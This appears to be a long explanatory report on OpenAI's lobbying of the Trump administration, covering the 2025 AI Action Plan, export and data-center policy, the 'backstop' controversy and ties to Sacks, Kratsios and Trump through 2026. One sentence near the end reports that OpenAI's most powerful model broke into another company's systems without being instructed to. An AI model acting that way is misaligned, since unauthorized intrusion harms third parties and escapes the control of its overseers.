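The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is 23 pages of recommendations, most of them assigned to a particular agency. Partnership on AI's *Understanding the US AI Action Plan* lists three executive orders that Trump signed the day the plan came out, on permits for data centers, exports of American AI, and "woke AI" in the federal government. Unlike the plan itself, the orders bind federal agencies.

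The administration used funding to put pressure on states over their AI laws. The Senate had rejected preemption three weeks before the plan came out, voting 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The White House told agencies to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding AI-related money, and to limit the money if the state's rules might make it less effective. It added that Washington should not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws", but did not explain how to tell a prudent law from a burdensome one.

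OpenAI had offered federal testing in exchange for legal protection. The White House accepted the testing but gave no legal protection. The plan directs the AI Safety Institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to work with developers to evaluate advanced models for national security risks. It also directs the center to look for back doors in foreign models, another of Lehane's suggestions.

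The plan does not mention copyright. Axios, citing one unnamed source, had reported on July 18 that the plan was unlikely to go far into the subject. Trump said in his speech on the day of the release that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article or book their models learn from. His remark strongly favored OpenAI's position, but it does not bind the courts.

The plan has no loans or purchase guarantees for data centers either, but Trump's permitting order directed the Commerce Department to start an initiative to support large data center projects financially. The order listed loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements as possible forms of support. Those are close to the measures Lehane had endorsed in March.

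| OpenAI's request | In the July 2025 plan | Related events |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from state AI laws in return for voluntary testing | Testing with developers; funding pressure on states; no legal protection | Trump order against state AI laws (December 2025); more efforts to regulate AI across the country (September 2026) |
| A looser diffusion rule with three tiers | Export packages for allies; tighter enforcement against China; no tiers | Commerce Department announced the rule's repeal (May 2025); export order (July 2025) |
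| Fair use for training on copyrighted work | Nothing | Supportive speech by Trump (July 2025) |
| Faster permits, credit support and purchase guarantees | Faster permits and federal land; no financing for data centers | Permitting order that also provides for financial support (July 2025) |
| Faster federal buying and security approval | AI access for all federal employees whose work could benefit; no change to FedRAMP | Pentagon awards to OpenAI and three competitors (July 2025) |

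The state-law request has made the least progress. OpenAI has continued to call for a national framework, most recently in *Keeping America out in front on AI*. In September, *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026) reported that bipartisan efforts to regulate AI were intensifying around the country while the company enlarged its policy staff. The Pentagon awards (*AI Policy Newsletter*, 2025) came on July 14, nine days before the plan, so the plan can't have produced them.

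OpenAI also stood to gain from a recommendation it had not asked for. The White House told officials to review every Federal Trade Commission investigation begun under Biden, including the one into OpenAI, to make sure none would "unduly burden AI innovation".

### Whether OpenAI influenced the plan

OpenAI's submission and the plan agree in many places, sometimes closely. Both propose "categorical exclusions" from environmental review for AI infrastructure, and both list electricians and heating and cooling technicians among the workers the country needs to train. Officials could have copied such details from the submission without saying so, since it carried a notice that the government might reuse its contents without attribution.

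But other organizations saw their own requests in the plan. Anthropic said many of the recommendations reflected its submission to OSTP. The wholesalers' trade association said the plan reflected several of its ideas, and a software industry group said the same of its ideas on worker training. All three statements appear in the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan*. Google had also asked for preemption, permissive copyright rules and lighter export controls in its March submission. Trump had promised faster permits and more electricity for AI before OSTP asked for comments.

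OpenAI's most distinctive proposals would be better evidence of influence, but most of them are missing from the plan. It contains neither the proposed exchange of testing for legal protection nor the revised tiers. The strongest candidate for such evidence is the financial support in the permitting order, although Lehane had already credited that idea to the administration. OpenAI may have influenced the plan in private, since Lehane told Axios in March that he had held many meetings with officials, but the published text can be explained without that influence.

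### Praise and a busy week in Washington

Lehane welcomed the plan on LinkedIn, writing that it would "fuel growth, opportunity, and innovation for everyone, everywhere," according to a press article excerpted in the AI Now Institute's *Trump's Big Beautiful L.L.M*. OpenAI did not respond to the publication's request for comment. Sarah Myers West, co-director of AI Now, a research institute critical of the industry, said the plan "reads like the wish list for Silicon Valley's big A.I. firms."

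Her description fits the sections on permits and regulation, but it fits the rest of the plan less well because much of OpenAI's list is absent. The plan also includes research on understanding and controlling AI systems, which OpenAI had not requested in its submission. Several safety advocates were pleasantly surprised, according to Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the plan "cautiously promising".

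The White House published its list of industry praise the next day. It quotes Anthropic, Meta and xAI but not OpenAI, Google or Microsoft.

Anthropic's response was more qualified than Lehane's. It approved of the plan's support for infrastructure, federal adoption and safety testing, but asked the administration to keep strong export controls and pay attention to catastrophic risks. It also wanted developers to be required to disclose how they test their models. Lehane's one quoted sentence contains no such requests. *Open Weights and Open Gates* (2025), the August 5 issue of OpenAI's policy newsletter, The Prompt, does not mention the plan. It announces models that anyone can download, a kind of release the plan encourages, and spends much of its length on Google's search monopoly. In October, OpenAI told Kratsios in a letter that it was pleased with the plan.

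The order on "woke AI" could cause problems for any company selling to the government. The plan recommends that agencies contract only with developers whose models are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, praised much of the plan, but its representative Peter Leroe-Muñoz complained in Axios' *What we're hearing on the AI action plan* (2025) that the order's language was ambiguous and that politics was "infecting" a technical discussion.

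Altman appeared at a Federal Reserve conference on July 22, the day before the plan's release, and OpenAI timed an economic analysis by its chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, to coincide with the visit. A source told Axios, in *Altman plans D.C. push to "democratize" AI economic benefits*, that OpenAI would argue for spreading AI's gains by putting the tools in more people's hands. OpenAI was responding to public fears about jobs, and its argument also promoted wider use of ChatGPT. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recently heightened those fears by predicting that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs.

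The day before Altman's appearance, *OpenAI to open first DC office to push policy goals* (Albergotti, 2025) carried the company's announcement of its first Washington office. At the office, called "The Workshop", OpenAI planned to train policymakers, teachers and nonprofit staff, sometimes giving them early looks at new products. Lehane told Albergotti that OpenAI had found its technology to be "our best lobbyist". Chan Park, who handled OpenAI's policy work in the United States and Canada, would run the office with Joe Larson, a new hire from the weapons company Anduril.

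### The drafter who joined OpenAI

Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio signed the plan's introduction. Dean Ball, then a senior adviser at OSTP, named them as the plan's authors in *America's AI Action Plan* on the day the plan came out. In his *Biography* he calls himself the "primary staff drafter", and the Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank he joined after leaving government, credits him as a co-author.

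In June 2026 Ball announced that he would join OpenAI on July 6 as head of a new team called Strategic Futures. He wrote in *That Untravell'd World* that he had been thinking for a few months about working inside an AI company when OpenAI approached him. His team reports to Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and works on catastrophic risk, AI that improves itself, effects on jobs, and relations between AI companies and governments. Its work includes proposals for legislation as well as OpenAI's internal rules.

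Ball's move gives OpenAI someone who knows how the administration makes AI policy, but it does not show that he favored the company while he was there. The Revolving Door Project's *Dean Ball*, a critical profile, dates his time at the White House from April to August 2025. He arrived after OpenAI sent its submission and left nearly a year before he took the OpenAI job. He has said he spoke extensively with OpenAI's leaders "over the years" but has not specified whether that included his months in government.

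Ball negotiated unusual freedom for a policy employee. OpenAI has no right to approve what he writes in his newsletter, in his forthcoming book or on X, and he may disagree with the company in public. Kwon told Axios that he expected disagreements and considered them "a good thing" (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026). On August 20, Ball launched his team's blog on OpenAI's website with *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), noting that the views in it were his own.

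## How close did OpenAI come to David Sacks, Michael Kratsios and the president?

Altman became closer to Trump than to either of the officials who ran Trump's AI policy. By mid-2025 he had met the president alone and was occasionally speaking to him by phone. David Sacks, the AI czar, had mocked OpenAI before he took office. He later backed policies that helped the company but publicly ruled out a federal rescue. OpenAI's documented dealings with Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, are mostly formal letters.

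### Sacks before and after his appointment

Sacks, a venture capitalist and former PayPal executive, looked like bad news for OpenAI when Trump picked him on December 5, 2024. He was a friend of Musk, and his firm, Craft Ventures, had invested an undisclosed sum in xAI. A month earlier he had said on his podcast that OpenAI had "gone from nonprofit philanthropy to piranha for-profit company", according to *OpenAI’s nightmare* (Goldman, 2024). Altman congratulated Sacks on X the evening he was picked, and Musk replied to Altman with a laughing emoji.

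Goldman described two ways the appointment could go. Sacks and Musk might steer government contracts to their own companies and push for a crackdown on OpenAI, or Altman might benefit from Sacks's dislike of regulation. Sacks had complained that Biden's 2023 order on AI ended the free market in software. Published policy fits the second prediction better, since Sacks co-signed the AI Action Plan, which gave OpenAI much of what it wanted on permits.

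There is less evidence about how Altman and Sacks got along. Both attended a dinner with Trump at Mar-a-Lago in March 2025 for people who had each given $1 million to his super PAC, according to the July report in To Vima. The report doesn't say whether Altman had paid or whether he and Sacks spoke.

Late that year the New York Times published an investigation into whether Sacks's government work was benefiting his own investments and his friends, and Altman publicly defended him. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) accuses Sacks of steering AI policy to benefit industry. If this is true, Altman's company is among those that would gain the most, so his defense of Sacks is better evidence of a shared interest than of a friendship.

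### The Abu Dhabi deal

OpenAI's biggest foreign project in 2025 depended on the administration. The United Arab Emirates had money for a giant data center campus but needed American chips, which Biden's export limits restricted. To Vima reported that the deal was possible only because Trump's officials had decided to roll back those limits.

OpenAI was to get the first of the campus's five gigawatts. The rest would go to other technology companies, most likely including xAI. G42, the Emirati partner, agreed to fund the site and a project of similar size in the United States, according to TechRepublic's *Musk Tried to Torpedo OpenAI UAE Deal Unless His Company Was Included* (2025), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report.

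Musk learned of the deal shortly before Trump's tour of the Gulf in May and decided to join the trip. He told G42 officials that Trump would never approve the project unless xAI was part of it. They had reason to take him seriously, because he still worked for the president. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, who controlled G42, had invested in both OpenAI and xAI through MGX. At one point aides pulled Trump out of a meeting to deal with the dispute.

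Trump and his officials reviewed the terms and went ahead, but Musk stopped Altman and Trump from announcing the deal together. A senior White House official gave the Journal a milder account of Musk's behavior, saying he had "relayed his concerns about fairness for all AI companies".

Sacks argued publicly for selling more American chips to the Gulf, which was the policy OpenAI needed. But neither TechRepublic nor To Vima says he negotiated OpenAI's part of the deal. Both attribute the decisions to Trump and unnamed officials.

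The outcome shows that by May 2025 Trump would not let his biggest donor block an OpenAI project. It is weaker evidence that he was doing Altman a favor, because he wanted deals to announce on his tour and the campus would also serve OpenAI's competitors.

### The letter to Kratsios

OpenAI made its fullest set of requests after the Action Plan in an 11-page letter that Lehane sent to Kratsios on October 27 (Lehane, 2025). The letter was a public comment to OSTP, which any company could have submitted, so it does not show that the two men knew each other well. Lehane thanked OSTP for consulting the industry and said he looked forward to discussing his proposals. OpenAI gained a more personal link to Kratsios in 2026, when Dean Ball, who had worked in his office, joined the company.

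Most of the letter is about electricity. Lehane wrote that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States 51, a difference he called the "electron gap". He asked OSTP to set a national target of 100 new gigawatts a year, about twice what the United States added in 2024. To reach it, he wanted faster environmental reviews, more transmission lines, and quicker grid connections for data centers that can cut their power use when supplies run short.

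He also asked for several kinds of financial help:

- **A wider tax credit.** Companies that build chip factories can claim the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit. Lehane wanted Congress to extend it to chip suppliers, grid equipment, AI servers and AI data centers. The credit is worth 35 percent, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025).
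- **Grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers.** This money would go to makers of things like transformers, cables, copper and electrical steel.
- **A strategic reserve of raw materials.** The government would stockpile copper, aluminum and rare earths, much as it does oil.

Under another proposal, "Classified Stargate", private investors and the government would build secure data centers for defense and intelligence work. Lehane justified it by citing a shortage of AI chips in the government's classified systems. OpenAI would be an obvious candidate to supply the models.

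Lehane also revived his March proposal to trade voluntary testing for protection from state AI laws. This time he was more generous to the states, calling them "laboratories for democracy" and suggesting that they keep a role in child safety, education and job training.

### The backstop dispute

On November 5, nine days after Lehane sent the letter, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, caused a public argument about federal money by talking about a government "backstop" at a Wall Street Journal event. A backstop is a guarantee that would cover lenders' losses if a borrower could not repay. Friar said it could make financing much cheaper and let a company borrow more against each dollar of its own money. When the interviewer, Sarah Krouse, asked whether she meant a federal backstop for investment in chips, Friar said "Exactly," according to the exchange published by The Blaze, a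 conservative outlet.

Her reasoning was financially sound. A government guarantee lets a lender charge less interest and cover more of the cost because taxpayers take on most of the lender's risk.

Krouse also asked whether OpenAI was discussing such a backstop with the White House. Friar said officials were "always" asking for the company's views as an expert on the sector. Pressed on whether anything tangible was in the works, she said there was nothing to announce and nothing going on at that moment, according to the transcript in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI Sarah Friar sparks firestorm in suggesting federal government “backstop”* (2025).

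She retracted the remark on LinkedIn late the same day. "OpenAI is not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments," she wrote, adding that the word had "muddied the point", as Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree* reported. She said she meant that government and industry both had to help expand the country's industrial capacity.

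Sacks responded on X the next day: "There will be no federal bailout for AI." He said the country had at least five major companies building advanced models and that others would replace any that failed. He thought the government should make permitting and power generation easier. He didn't name Friar but gave her credit for clarifying her comments, according to *Sam Altman says he doesn’t want the government to bail out OpenAI*.

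Altman then posted a long statement. "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers," he wrote, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). He also wrote that OpenAI should be allowed to fail, and that other companies would carry on if it did. But he suggested that the government could invest in its own data centers and guarantee loans for new American chip factories, according to a CNN report on KION's website.

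On November 7, unnamed officials said the administration had no plans to consider a backstop, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

Critics, including the AI commentator Gary Marcus, soon said the October letter appeared to contradict Altman's denial, as The Decoder's *OpenAI faces questions over calls for government support* (2025) reported. They were partly wrong about loan guarantees, because Lehane had requested those for manufacturers and Altman had denied wanting them for OpenAI's data centers. The tax credit is harder to defend because, although it isn't a guarantee, it would have cut the cost of AI data centers directly, at public expense.

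OpenAI's March submission would have been better evidence for the critics, because in it Lehane endorsed government guarantees for AI infrastructure. OpenAI may have changed its mind by November, but Altman did not say so and wrote as if the company's position had always been clear.

Sacks's statement was also narrower than it sounded, because a bailout rescues a company after it fails, and Friar was talking about a guarantee that would help a company borrow. Trump's July permitting order had already listed loans and loan guarantees as possible support for data centers. Nvidia later provided some of this help by agreeing to guarantee part of OpenAI's Ohio campus.

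A November 18 letter to Sacks and Kratsios about the dispute, published by the Senate Banking Committee, raised the possibility that OpenAI had "a deliberate strategy to entangle itself with the federal government" and the economy so that the government would have to rescue it. OpenAI's requests fit that suspicion, but they also fit the simpler explanation that the company wanted cheaper financing.

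In January 2026, Senator Warren's office (2026) returned to the subject, contrasting OpenAI's requests for public support with reports that its stock compensation averaged $1.5 million per employee.

### Altman's direct line to Trump

Altman saw Trump in June 2025 at the president's golf club in Bedminster, New Jersey, about two weeks after Trump's break with Musk. They had a long meeting alone and then ate with Trump's top donors. Trump introduced him to the club's members as "a very brilliant man" and added, "I hope he's right about AI." To Vima's account relies on unnamed people, but it is specific, and OpenAI did not distance itself from it. A spokesperson told the Journal that Trump was "thinking big about American AI" and that the company looked forward to working with him.

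On July 4, Altman wrote on X that the Democratic Party had moved away from him and left him "politically homeless". He said he believed in "techno-capitalism", meaning encouraging people to get rich and then finding ways to share the wealth. He wrote that the Democrats had seemed fairly close to this view when he was 20 but were "losing the plot" by the time he was 30.

Altman's record doesn't fit that timeline very well. He turned 30 in 2015, but he endorsed Clinton the next year and was still giving to Biden in 2023. He may have thought the Democrats were the better of two bad options, but that isn't what he said in July.

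Altman was also still helping a Democrat in 2025. In the first months of Trump's term, he held a fundraiser for Senator Mark Warner, who was up for re-election in 2026. The Information reported that it was his first fundraiser for a Democrat since 2022, and its weekend editor, Abram Brown, saw it as a bet that Trump's power would fade. Altman privately told associates that he regretted his harshest words about Trump and could imagine voting Republican in the next election. He doesn't consider himself a Republican, though, and the label "politically homeless" was convenient because he needed friends in both parties.

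Altman also attended Trump's White House dinner for technology executives that September. He was one of many guests, so the dinner is weaker evidence of a personal relationship than the meeting in Bedminster.

### Relations in 2026

Sacks stepped down as AI czar in March 2026 but kept advising Trump. In June he complained that "Dario and Sam", meaning Amodei and Altman, had damaged public trust by predicting huge job losses (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). In September he told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". He still sided with the industry against regulation, but he thought Altman had helped create the public mood that made regulation more likely.

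OpenAI also began dealing with the White House over the release of new models. *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the company agreed to give the government an early look at its latest models, after officials raised worries about GPT-5.6. The next month Altman was due in Washington to brief the administration on OpenAI's most powerful model and press for quick approval. That model had broken into another company's systems without being instructed to, according to *What OpenAI will show the White House this week* (2026). Trump was then preparing a voluntary process for approving advanced models before their release. Because OpenAI now had regular business with the government, frequent contact is a poorer measure of friendship in 2026 than in 2025.

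Altman apparently could still reach the president. MS NOW, citing three people, reported that he met Trump backstage at the Republican convention on September 10, at Altman's request, to talk about AI and its growing power. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*Trump privately met with OpenAI’s Altman at GOP convention, MS Now reports*, 2026).

Less than three weeks later, Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed an accord at the White House. The companies voluntarily committed to internal safety controls, outside audits and board oversight. Greg Brockman, by then a major Trump donor, signed for OpenAI. Musk was back in favor and sat at Trump's left during lunch, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

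Altman was giving the main speech at OpenAI's developer conference that day, Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, so his absence was probably not a snub. Sacks wrote on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership.

Altman was less enthusiastic. In an interview recorded on October 2, he called the accord "a good start" and "much better than nothing" but said that in some sense it had "no real power" and that more would be needed (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start*). He had also attended Trump's state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, though he said he was not in the room for the substantive talks.
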